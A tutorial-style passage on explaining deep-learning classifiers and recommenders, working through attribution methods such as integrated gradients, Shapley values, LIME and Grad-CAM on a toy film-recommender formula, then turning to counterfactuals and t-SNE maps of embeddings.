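# Explaining deep-learning classifiers and recommenders by visualising their data and decision pathways

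## What a deep classifier or recommender computes, and what explaining it means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods that help people understand how a machine-learning system reached its output. Much of the work concerns deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic. The weights used in that arithmetic are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Some of these networks are classifiers, which assign a label or a risk score to an input, for instance a diagnosis to an X-ray. Others are recommenders, which choose the films, posts or products that a person sees. Both are black boxes because people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. Researchers often try to explain them with pictures, such as a coloured overlay on the X-ray or a diagram that links a film to a viewer's past choices.

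Work on explaining recommenders began well before deep learning took over the field. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl studied collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They tested different explanations on users, who found a histogram of those similar people's ratings the most compelling. The larger push came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which drew up an explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the programme needed more explainable models, good interfaces for presenting explanations, and an understanding of the psychology of explanation.

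### From a picture to class probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same to the results of the first, so each of its numbers depends on a larger patch of the photograph, and this continues through dozens of layers. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 25 million weights, reduces the image to a list of 2,048 numbers called an embedding, which is the network's internal representation of the image.

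The last layer turns the embedding into one score per class. For each class, it multiplies the embedding, number by number, by that class's row of 2,048 weights and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "fox" become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. Anyone explaining the label "dog" therefore has to decide whether to explain the score or the probability. A detail in the picture can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the dog score, by lowering the score for "wolf".

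Classifiers that can assign several labels to one input, such as several findings on one X-ray, convert each score to a probability separately. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and mix information among them at each layer, but they also output class scores.

### From a viewing history to a list

A recommender has far more possible outputs than a classifier. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), and YouTube chooses from billions of videos. A large network cannot score billions of items each time someone opens an app, so engineers have usually split the work into a first stage that uses little computation to select candidates and a second that uses more to rank them.

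The social network X published the code of its "For You" feed on GitHub in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The accompanying documentation (X, 2026) describes every stage, and a film service could use the same stages with films in place of posts. One network turns the user's history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another turns each item into an embedding of the same length. The system then takes the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. If the user's embedding is (2, 1), a film with the embedding (1, 1) gets 3 and a film with the embedding (−1, 1) gets −1. The items with the highest dot products become candidates.

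A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then takes the history and the candidates as input. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. The ranking score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights on the hostile actions. Further rules lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The system sorts the remaining posts by score and shows the top of the list. A post's position may therefore depend on the network's predictions, the weights on them, or a rule that has nothing to do with the network.

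The design of the largest recommenders is changing. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the established design most of the parameters sit in embedding tables, which hold a learned row of numbers for each item. Netflix's production rankers add thousands of hand-made features and many interactions among them, according to *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026). The newer systems borrow from language models. YouTube now runs one in production that takes a watch history as a sequence of codes and text and generates the codes of candidate videos. Li and colleagues wrote out Netflix histories as text and had a language model score the entire catalogue in one pass. Their system beat the existing ranker in an online test.

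Some teams have removed the stages altogether. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) generated the whole Netflix homepage with a single transformer of about 200 million parameters. In an online test, it raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24% and cut response time by 20%. At Yandex Music, one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.41% more active users. Both companies were measuring their own products, and the change is far from complete. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published systems and found that a generative model most often still supplies candidates, typically 100 to 1,500, to a separate ranker. *DRanker* (Khokher, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses a transformer over viewing histories, for the Disney+ homepage, but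 found that simpler designs consistently beat more complex ones.

The architecture affects what there is to explain. A film can be missing from a list because the ranker gave it a low score or because it never became a candidate, and explaining the ranking score won't reveal the second cause. Such losses can be large. Chen and colleagues trained a recommender further with reinforcement learning, a common method, and tested it on purchases of office products. Of the items that shoppers went on to choose and that the model had earlier ranked in its top 500, 22% had dropped out of the top 500. Single-model designs raise a different difficulty. X's ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the reason for a score concerns one user and one post. GenPage picks each title based on the titles already on the page, so the reason for a choice may lie in the row above it.

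### Why the weights do not explain the output

The model's owner can inspect all of this arithmetic. The number of weights is one obstacle to understanding it, but even a reader with unlimited time would be stuck, because a single weight has no fixed meaning.

Rotating all the embeddings in the dot-product example by 90 degrees changes every list of numbers but leaves the recommendations the same. The user moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the first film from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the second from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), but the products are still 3 and −1. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't tie the first number of an embedding to "science fiction" or any other quality.

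In a classifier, a weight's effect also changes from image to image. Each convolutional layer replaces negative totals with zero, so a weight that contributes to a total may affect the output for one photograph but not for the next. The weights completely determine the output, but they aren't divided into parts that a person could recognise as reasons.

### A recommender small enough to read

A toy model makes the remaining problems easier to see. It scores the film *The Martian* for a user by the formula

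f = 2a + b + 3ab − c

where a is 1 if the user has watched *Alien* and 0 otherwise, b does the same for *Blade Runner*, and c for *Notting Hill*. Researchers commonly encode histories this way: Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, represent each user as a row of ones and zeros, one for each item in the catalogue. The term 3ab is an interaction, a miniature of those in Netflix's rankers, and adds 3 points only for someone who has seen both science-fiction films. The formula yields eight possible scores.

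| User has watched | Without *Notting Hill* | With *Notting Hill* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither science-fiction film | 0 | −1 |
| *Alien* only | 2 | 1 |
| *Blade Runner* only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

The user has watched all three films, so f = 5. In this example, the best rival film scores 2 whatever the user's history, so *The Martian* ranks first.

Even when the formula is known, the question "how much did *Alien* contribute?" has no single answer. Deleting *Alien* on its own from the history lowers the score by 5, to 0. Deleting only *Blade Runner* lowers it by 4, to 1, and deleting only *Notting Hill* raises it by 1, to 6. The three effects add up to 8, although the whole score is 5, because deleting either science-fiction film removes the 3 points of their interaction, so those points are counted twice. Attribution methods, which assign each input a numerical share of the output, differ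 in how they divide those 3 points.

The toy's formula is a built-in explanation, since people can read the same formula that computes the score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. For example, some designers run a simple, readable recommender beside a black box and show users the simple recommender's reason whenever the two agree on an item. But the black box may have chosen that item for a different reason.

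Explanations also differ in scope. The formula covers the whole model, while "*Blade Runner* added 4 points" describes one decision. It would be wrong to read that statement as a rule about the model, because *Blade Runner* adds 1 point for a user who has not seen *Alien*.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language-processing systems and warned against conflating the two. Papers on recommenders often call faithfulness "fidelity". Barkan and colleagues complain that most research on explaining recommendations has concentrated on persuasiveness, clarity and user satisfaction, and rarely checked fidelity.

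Suppose the film service shows the user this message: "You watched *Alien* and *Blade Runner*. Ridley Scott directed both, and he also directed *The Martian*." Every statement in it is true, and most viewers would accept it as the reason for the recommendation. But the formula has no term for a director. Someone who has seen *Gladiator*, *Thelma & Louise* and every other film by Scott except *Alien* and *Blade Runner* gets a score of 0 for *The Martian*, so the message is plausible but unfaithful. It would mislead a user who wanted to know which change to their history would change the list, even if Scott's admirers shaped the viewing records from which the model learned its coefficients.

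An explanation can seem odd to users even when it is faithful to the formula. Given the explanation "*Notting Hill* counted against *The Martian*", many would wonder why a romantic comedy should matter at all.

In the toy example, anyone can check a message against the formula. A real network has no readable formula, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and observing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Some explanations are produced in ways that don't guarantee faithfulness at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second component trained on human-written explanations to produce a text justifying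 the model's output. Its training rewards text that resembles what people write, whether or not the model worked that way.

### What people draw, and what they need it for

A visualisation can mark the inputs that mattered for an output, such as pixels or watched films. It can also show representations by placing images or users on a map according to their embeddings, so that those the network represents similarly lie close together. Or it can show paths, the steps that lead from input to decision. In recommenders, the path shown often runs through a database of facts, like the one from *Alien* through Ridley Scott to *The Martian*, and the model may never have used those facts.

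People want different things from such visualisations. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions users ask about a system, including when it fails and how to correct an error. Developers ask the same questions when debugging. For example, one image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. A developer looking for such a shortcut needs the explanation to be faithful above all, because a plausible heatmap over the horse would hide the fault.

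Oversight raises another of Gunning's questions, "When can I trust you?" A doctor who reviews a classifier's output has to decide when to overrule it. An explanation helps with that decision only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong than when it is right.

The purpose of explaining a recommendation to a user is to help them choose. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, point out that most services give people little information about why an item appeared and few ways to correct the selection. A faithful explanation would show the toy recommender's user that removing *Notting Hill* raises *The Martian* to 6, and that removing *Alien* takes it off the top of the list.

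The remaining purpose is to support legal challenges. Someone refused a bank loan because of a model's score may want grounds to contest the decision, and some laws require explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the applicant could spend an appeal disputing a reason that played no part in the refusal.

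## Heatmaps and scores that show which inputs mattered

For an image, an attribution method scores each pixel or patch, and software draws the scores as colours over the picture to make a heatmap. For a recommender, the method scores the items in a user's history, so a ranked list is usually enough. Every method compares the real input with other inputs the model might have received, and the scores differ between methods mainly because the comparisons differ.

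### Gradients and deletions

The comparison that requires the least computation is with an almost identical input. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score f changes when input i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, calculates this rate for every input in one backward pass through the network. A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, and a common type of heatmap shows the largest absolute value of the three. Bright spots mark the places where a small change of colour would change the class score most.

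The toy recommender computes f = 2a + b + 3ab − c. For the user who has watched all three films, the derivative is 2 + 3b = 5 for *Alien*, 4 for *Blade Runner* and −1 for *Notting Hill*.

A derivative can be tiny even when the input matters a lot, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose the film service turns the toy score into a probability of watching with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 5 becomes 99.3%, where the curve is almost flat, so the derivative of the probability for *Alien* is only about 0.03. Yet deleting *Alien* lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 50%.

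Occlusion measures deletions directly, with the formula

attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

and tells the user what would happen to the output if one part were missing. For a photograph, a program covers one patch with grey, runs the classifier again, records the drop in the class score and moves on to the next patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 196 patches of 16 by 16, so the full map takes 196 extra runs. The size of the patch limits what the map can reveal, since a patch much smaller than a dog's ear may leave enough of the ear visible to keep the score up. The grey square is also new content. If the training photographs contained no grey squares, part of the drop may come from the square and not from the loss of what lies under it.

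In the toy example, the earlier deletions gave 5, 4 and −1. These add up to 8 instead of 5 because they count the interaction twice. The gradient gives the same numbers because the formula is linear in each film when the others are held fixed.

Deleting one input at a time can also miss evidence. A recommender might give a score of 6 to anyone who has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* or both, and 0 to everyone else. For a user who has watched both, deleting either film leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of 0 even though the score depends only on them. The same problem can occur with a photograph of two dogs, because when the grey patch covers one dog, the other still supports the label.

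### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids both the flat spots and the double counting by looking at a whole series of inputs. It starts from a baseline z, such as a black image or an empty history, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at z + t(x − z)

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line, averages the results for each input and multiplies each average by the amount that input changed. These products divide the difference between the baseline's score and the real example's score among the inputs.

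For the toy user and an empty baseline, the points on the line are (t, t, t). The derivative for *Alien* is 2 + 3t, which rises from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. The derivative for *Blade Runner* rises from 1 to 4 and averages 2.5, and the one for *Notting Hill* stays at −1. The attributions add up to 5, which is the user's score minus the score of 0 for an empty history. For any smooth model, the attributions add up to the difference between these two scores. In this example, the 3 points from the interaction are split equally between the two science-fiction films.

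The choice of baseline can completely change which inputs get credit. If the baseline is a user who has watched *Blade Runner* and *Notting Hill* but not *Alien*, the baseline score is also 0, but now *Alien* gets all 5 points. The other films get nothing because the two histories don't differ in them. Both results are correct, each for its own baseline. For the same reason, a black pixel in a photograph gets no credit against a black baseline (xᵢ − zᵢ = 0), even if it belongs to the black cat that the classifier labelled.

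### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players here and the model's score is the payoff. The method adds the inputs one by one, notes how much the score rises at each addition, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. With n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

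where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Three films can be added in six orders. *Alien* adds 2 points in the three orders where it comes before *Blade Runner* and 5 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. *Blade Runner* adds 1 or 4 and gets 2.5, and *Notting Hill* always adds −1. In the example where either science-fiction film is enough for 6 points, whichever comes first adds all 6, so each gets 3, whereas deletion gave both 0. Shapley values therefore suit someone who wants to divide credit fairly, including credit for evidence that several inputs share.

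These results match those of integrated gradients because the formula only adds and multiplies the inputs and never multiplies an input by itself. The two methods always agree on such formulas when they start from an empty baseline. A deep network usually isn't a formula of this kind, so the methods generally give different results for it.

The main obstacle to computing Shapley values exactly is the number of combinations. Three films have 8, but users in MovieLens 1M, a standard collection of film ratings, have an average of about 95 films, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁸. SHAP, a family of techniques published in 2017, approximates Shapley values with less computation, for example by sampling combinations or by passing attributions backwards through the network layer by layer. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, sorted each user's items into ten clusters and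 computed Shapley values for the clusters, which leaves 1,024 combinations. This makes the computation feasible, but it credits groups of films rather than individual ones.

SHAP also requires a choice about how to represent a missing input. In the toy example, an absent film is a 0, but a photograph can't have missing pixels, so the software has to fill the gap with grey, blur or content from other images. The SHAP values depend on which fill it uses.

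### LIME

LIME, published in 2016, explains a decision with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box near one input. It creates many variations of the input by switching parts on and off. In an image, the parts are usually patches of similar colour, and LIME switches a patch off by painting over it. It runs the black box on every variation, then fits a linear formula to the results by least squares, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. The coefficients it reports indicate how each part moves the score, on average, among inputs similar to this one.

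"Similar" is a setting that the user of LIME chooses. With all eight histories of the toy weighted equally, the best linear fit is

−0.75 + 3.5a + 2.5b − c

which has the same coefficients as the Shapley values. The fit misses every one of the eight true scores by 0.75, since no linear formula can reproduce the interaction. If each deletion cuts a history's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 4.4, 3.4 and −1. As the weight concentrates on the user's own history and its nearest neighbours, they approach 5, 4 and −1, the results of deleting one film at a time. So LIME can give either of the earlier answers or anything in between, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. SHAP's inventors found a particular set of weights that makes a regression of this kind return the Shapley values for any model.

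| Method | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Notting Hill* | Sum | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Deletion | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | One run per part |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 5 | Tens to hundreds of gradients |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 5 | One run per combination, or a sample of them |
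| LIME, equal weights | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 5 | One run per variation, often a thousand or more |
| LIME, each deletion quarters the weight | 4.4 | 3.4 | −1 | 6.8 | The same |

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, also from 2017, works on the inside of a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, known as feature maps. A high number in a grid means that some pattern is present at that position. Grad-CAM estimates how much each pattern counts towards a class and adds up the grids accordingly. The weight of feature map Aᵏ for class c is the average derivative of the class score over all the positions in the map:

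αₖ = average of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏ over positions

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ResNet-50 averages each grid to get its embedding, so for this network αₖ is the last layer's weight for that class and that embedding number, divided by 49. The method needs one forward pass and a short backward pass, and it shows roughly where in the image the network detected patterns that raise the class score.

Two 2-by-2 feature maps can illustrate the arithmetic. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] with a weight of 0.5, so its pattern appears in the top left and supports the class. The second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of −0.25, so its pattern appears in the bottom right and counts against the class. The weighted sum is [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]. The evidence for and against the class is equally strong, but the formula then replaces negative values with zero, and the heatmap becomes [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. The bottom right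 corner now looks the same as the two corners where neither pattern appears. A doctor can't tell from such a heatmap whether any region of the X-ray counted against the diagnosis.

The smooth outlines of a Grad-CAM picture can also mislead. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, and the software that enlarges the grid blends the cells into soft blobs, so the exact edge of a blob comes from the blending.

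Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to them or used their attention weights, which control how much information each image patch takes from each other patch. Rollout combines these weights across layers to trace the influence of every patch. Basic rollout produces the same map for every class because the model computes the attention weights before the class scores. Some versions add gradients to make the map specific to one class.

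### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that would change the output. It gives the user something to act on, whereas an attribution gives only a score. In the toy example, removing either *Alien* or *Blade Runner* drops *The Martian* below its rival's score of 2. These changes are equally small, so "without *Alien*, the service would not have put *The Martian* first" is true but omits that removing *Blade Runner* would also work.

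Real histories seem to have many such alternatives. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) compared the removal sets that two explainers found for the same recommendations. One explainer was a trained network, and the other ranked the items in the history by how close their embeddings were to that of the recommended item. Even when both explainers needed sets of similar size, the overlap averaged between 0.16 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (identical lists) that gives more weight to the top of the list.

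These sets are often too long to show to a user. The standard procedure deletes the items with the highest attributions one by one, rerunning the recommender until the target has fallen far enough in the ranking. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke required a fall of ten places. With their better-trained explainer, they had to delete an average of 12 or 18 films for MovieLens, depending on the recommender, and 6 to 8 items for collections from Yahoo Music and Pinterest. They suspect that users would struggle with more than five.

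Better search would make the sets only a little smaller. Testing every subset of a history takes exponential time, so the researchers tried it only for MovieLens users whose sets were already fairly small. The smallest possible sets contained 7 films on average, compared with 8 or 10 from the trained explainer. The toy example is misleadingly tidy because in a real recommender dozens of films may each contribute a little, and the user would have to remove many of them to make a difference.

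Some recommendations have no counterfactual of this kind, because a very popular film may stay near the top whatever the user deletes. A correct removal set can also sound absurd if only a different kind of viewer would have skipped those films. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke imagine telling a science-fiction fan that *Interstellar* would disappear from their recommendations if they had never watched *Star Wars*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *2001*.

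The phrase "if you had not watched *Alien*" can also mean two things. Most methods delete the film from the input and leave the model as it is. ACCENT, an explainer for neural recommenders, estimates what would happen if the film had also been missing from the training data. In the toy example, that would mean refitting the coefficients 2, 1, 3 and −1 to slightly different records. When a user deletes a film from their history, the change to the input takes effect immediately, but the change to the training data takes effect only after the company retrains the model.

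Counterfactuals are harder to use with photographs than with viewing histories, which people can still read after a film is deleted. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's label is often a faint pattern of noise spread over the whole image, which people can't see or learn from. Designers of visual counterfactuals therefore restrict the search to changes that look natural, so the explanation depends partly on what the restriction allows.

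### Sparse histories and ambiguous gaps

Most attribution methods were developed for images, in which every pixel has a value, but a viewing history is almost entirely zeros. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven counterfactual explainers on three datasets in which between 97% and 99.6% of possible user-item pairs are empty. An empty cell is also ambiguous, since the user may dislike the film, never have heard of it, or have seen it in a cinema. The recommender receives a 0 in every case, and it may well have learned something from the pattern of zeros.

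Integrated gradients with an empty baseline can't pick this up. A film that the user has not watched is 0 in both the baseline and the real history, so it stays at 0 all along the line between them and its attribution is 0. For example, a toy user who has watched the two science-fiction films but not *Notting Hill* has a score of 6. Starting from the empty history, *Alien* gets 3.5, *Blade Runner* gets 2.5 and *Notting Hill* gets 0. If the baseline is instead someone who has watched only *Notting Hill* and has a score of −1, the input for that film, c, falls from 1 to 0 along the line. *Notting Hill* then gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, so its absence counts as a reason for the recommendation. The attributions of 3.5, 2.5 and 1 add up to the 7-point difference between the two users' scores.

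SPINRec, which Barkan and colleagues designed for recommenders, makes comparisons of this second kind. It picks real users' histories at random and uses each as a baseline for integrated gradients, producing one attribution map per baseline. It then tests every map on the recommender, for instance by deleting the films with the highest attributions and measuring how far the recommended film falls. The map with the best result becomes the explanation. In the paper's tests, using more than about ten baselines hardly improved the result. Most of the computing time goes into testing the maps.

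Because the method chooses the best of ten maps, the baseline may be any user who happened to produce a good map, so two explanations for the same person may rest on comparisons with different users. Averaging the maps would avoid this, and Barkan and colleagues mention the average as a further candidate. They report higher fidelity than rival methods on metrics of the same type as the one that selects the map. Plain integrated gradients, without the sampling, came close behind in several of their comparisons.

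Real baselines don't solve the other problem with histories, which is that the line from z to x passes through fractional values of inputs that can only be 0 or 1. Replacing the term 3ab in the toy example with 3a²b leaves all eight scores unchanged, because a is always 0 or 1. But integrated gradients from an empty history now gives *Alien* 4 points and *Blade Runner* 2, instead of 3.5 and 2.5. The attributions depend on how the formula behaves at values such as a = 0.5, which never occur in the data. Shapley values and deletions use only inputs of 0 and 1, so their results don't change.

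A graph-based recommender computes its scores from the whole network of users and items, not just one user's history, so an explainer can also delete links that belong to other people. Nguyen and colleagues found that two such explainers removed tens of thousands of links on the larger collections. An explanation that long may help an engineer, but no user could act on it.

### Explainers that learn

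SHAP, LIME and SPINRec compute attributions from scratch for every recommendation. The alternative is to train a second network to predict them. Barkan, Bogina and colleagues introduced one such network, LXR ("Learning to eXplain Recommendations"), in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*. LXR takes a user's history and a recommended item and outputs a mask m, which gives each film in the history a number between 0 and 1. The recommendation supposedly depends on the films with high numbers.

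No one has a list of correct explanations from which LXR could learn, so its training signal comes from the recommender itself. The recommender's weights stay frozen while the explainer's weights change. *Why This, Not That?* builds on LXR and spells out a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, with parts that show the principle:

keep: −log f(x × m)

remove: +log f(x × (1 − m))

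size: the sum of all the numbers in m

Here f is the recommender's predicted score for the item, between 0 and 1. The "keep" part is small if the highlighted films alone produce a high score. The "remove" part is small if the score falls sharply without them, and the "size" part discourages the explainer from highlighting everything. Training requires derivatives of f, so the recommender must be differentiable, but its internal design doesn't otherwise matter. After training, each explanation takes a single run of the small network.

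On the toy user, ignoring the conversion to a range between 0 and 1, the mask (1, 1, 0) does very well because keeping *Alien* and *Blade Runner* gives a score of 6 and removing them leaves −1. The mask (1, 0, 0) keeps fewer films but gives a score of only 2. The size penalty set by the designers determines which mask is chosen. Both masks give *Notting Hill* a 0. Masks have no negative numbers, so a film that counted against the recommendation looks the same as one that made no difference, as in Grad-CAM's heatmaps.

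During training, a mask value of 0.4 gives the recommender a film that is 40% watched. Such fractions can introduce evidence that no real history contains. Nguyen and colleagues describe C2Explainer, an explainer for graphs that addresses this problem with a straight-through estimator, a training technique in which the network computes with whole links but training can still adjust them as if they were fractional.

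The mask is also only a prediction about the recommender, made by a network that is hard to interpret. Anyone with access to the recommender can check the mask by deleting the highlighted films, but they first have to decide which scores count as highlighted, and their choice of rule affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues deleted every item that LXR scored above 0.5. For one recommender on MovieLens, this removed 11 films on average and pushed the target out of the top three in 81% of cases. ACCENT, which checks the gap between scores as it adds deletions, removed about one film and succeeded in 18% of cases. Part of that difference comes from the number of films removed, so the success rates alone aren't enough to determine which explainer found the more important films.

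### "Why this?" and "why this rather than that?"

The toy calculations so far have explained the score of *The Martian* on its own. People often have an alternative in mind when they ask for a reason, and the answer can depend on which one. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions behind heatmaps along two dimensions. The first is the frame of reference. "Why husky?" is pointwise, while "why husky and not shih-tzu?" is contrastive. The second is the breadth of the category, which may be a single class such as husky or a group such as dogs. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for explaining why the image shows a dog and not a cat. If a heatmap is shown without its question, viewers have to guess which question it was made to address.

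Most attribution methods can handle a contrastive question, such as why an input was classified as A rather than B, with a small change. The software explains the difference between the two class scores, f_A − f_B, instead of the single score f_A. Evidence that raises both scores equally cancels out.

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the two feature maps had weights of 0.5 and −0.25 for class A. If their weights for class B are 0.5 and 0.25, subtracting B's weights from A's gives 0 and −0.5, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, −1]]. The top left corner, which was the only visible part of the ordinary heatmap for A, disappears because it supports both classes equally. Only the bottom right corner remains, and its negative value favours B. When Elisha and colleagues make contrastive maps, they skip the step that replaces negative values with zero, because negative evidence is informative there.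 With that step, this map would be blank.

An explanation of a probability is already partly contrastive, because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. The derivative of the probability of "dog" is a weighted sum of contrasts between "dog" and every other class, with each contrast weighted in proportion to the other class's probability. In the earlier example, with 11% for "wolf" and 4% for "fox", the contrast with "wolf" counts almost three times as much. Someone who wants to know why the label isn't "fox" should therefore compare "dog" with "fox" directly.

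The toy recommender needs a more interesting rival to show the effect. Replace the fixed rival with *Gravity*, and give it the score g = 4a − c, which is 3 for the user who has watched everything. *The Martian* leads by 2 points, and the lead as a formula is

f − g = −2a + b + 3ab

The Shapley values for the lead are −0.5 for *Alien*, 2.5 for *Blade Runner* and 0 for *Notting Hill*. *Alien* was the biggest reason for the score of *The Martian*, but it slightly favours *Gravity* in the comparison. *Notting Hill* doesn't affect the lead because it lowers both films' scores by one point. The counterfactual also changes. If the user deletes *Alien*, *The Martian* falls to 0 and *Gravity* to −1, so the order stays the same. Only deleting *Blade Runner* reverses the order, giving *The Martian* 1 and *Gravity* 3. The contrastive question therefore has a single smallest answer, whereas the pointwise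 question had two.

*Why This, Not That?* applies this idea to learned explainers. Its simplest version multiplies the higher item's LXR mask by 1 minus the lower item's mask, which leaves the films that support the higher item but not the lower one. With the mask (1, 1, 0) for *The Martian* and (1, 0, 0) for *Gravity*, the result is (0, 1, 0), which again picks out *Blade Runner*. A more elaborate version trains the explainer on the gap between the two scores. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues illustrate it with an invented user for whom a recommender trained on MovieLens ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* reversed the order. *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars* had much lower scores, though a person might well have guessed that they were the reason.

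A user's history doesn't always explain why an item wasn't recommended. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues give the example of a recommender trained on a general American audience, which might rank *Barbie* above *A Taste of Cherry*, an Iranian film that won the top prize at Cannes in 1997, for almost everyone. The true explanation would then be *Barbie*'s popularity.

Comparing a class with a group takes more care than comparing it with one other class. To answer "why sports car and not another car?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other nine cars' scores from the score for "sports car". A wheel that raised all ten scores by 1 point would change the difference by 1 − 9 = −8, and the map would mark it as strong evidence against "sports car" even though it doesn't help distinguish one car from another. Subtracting the average of the nine scores instead would cancel the wheel's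 effect, as in a comparison of two classes.

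## Pictures of training data and internal representations

Attributions estimate how much each input contributed to the output, but they don't show how the network represents those inputs internally. A heatmap can show that ResNet-50 relied on a patch of fur without showing whether the network detected a texture, a breed or an outdoor scene. Other visualisations use the network's embeddings, the activations of earlier layers, or the training examples.

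### Flat maps of embeddings

A ResNet-50 embedding is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Plotting thousands of these points on a page discards most of the information about their positions. The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to preserve which points are neighbours.

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, first turns distances into similarities. It centres a bell curve on each point xᵢ and computes

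p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all the other points. This is the probability of drawing j in a lottery for i's neighbour that favours close points. The user chooses a "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and usually lies between 5 and 50. The software then adjusts the width σᵢ for each point until the perplexity is right.

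Suppose one film has two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2. With a curve of width 1, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. Another film, in a sparser region, has two neighbours at distances 10 and 20. To reach the same perplexity, the software widens the curve to 10, which again gives probabilities of 82% and 18%, so the tenfold difference in spacing is lost before the software draws anything.

The program next averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs. It scatters the points at random on a plane and computes a similarity for each pair of map positions yᵢ and yⱼ:

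qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the same quantity summed over all pairs)

Then it moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the loss

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

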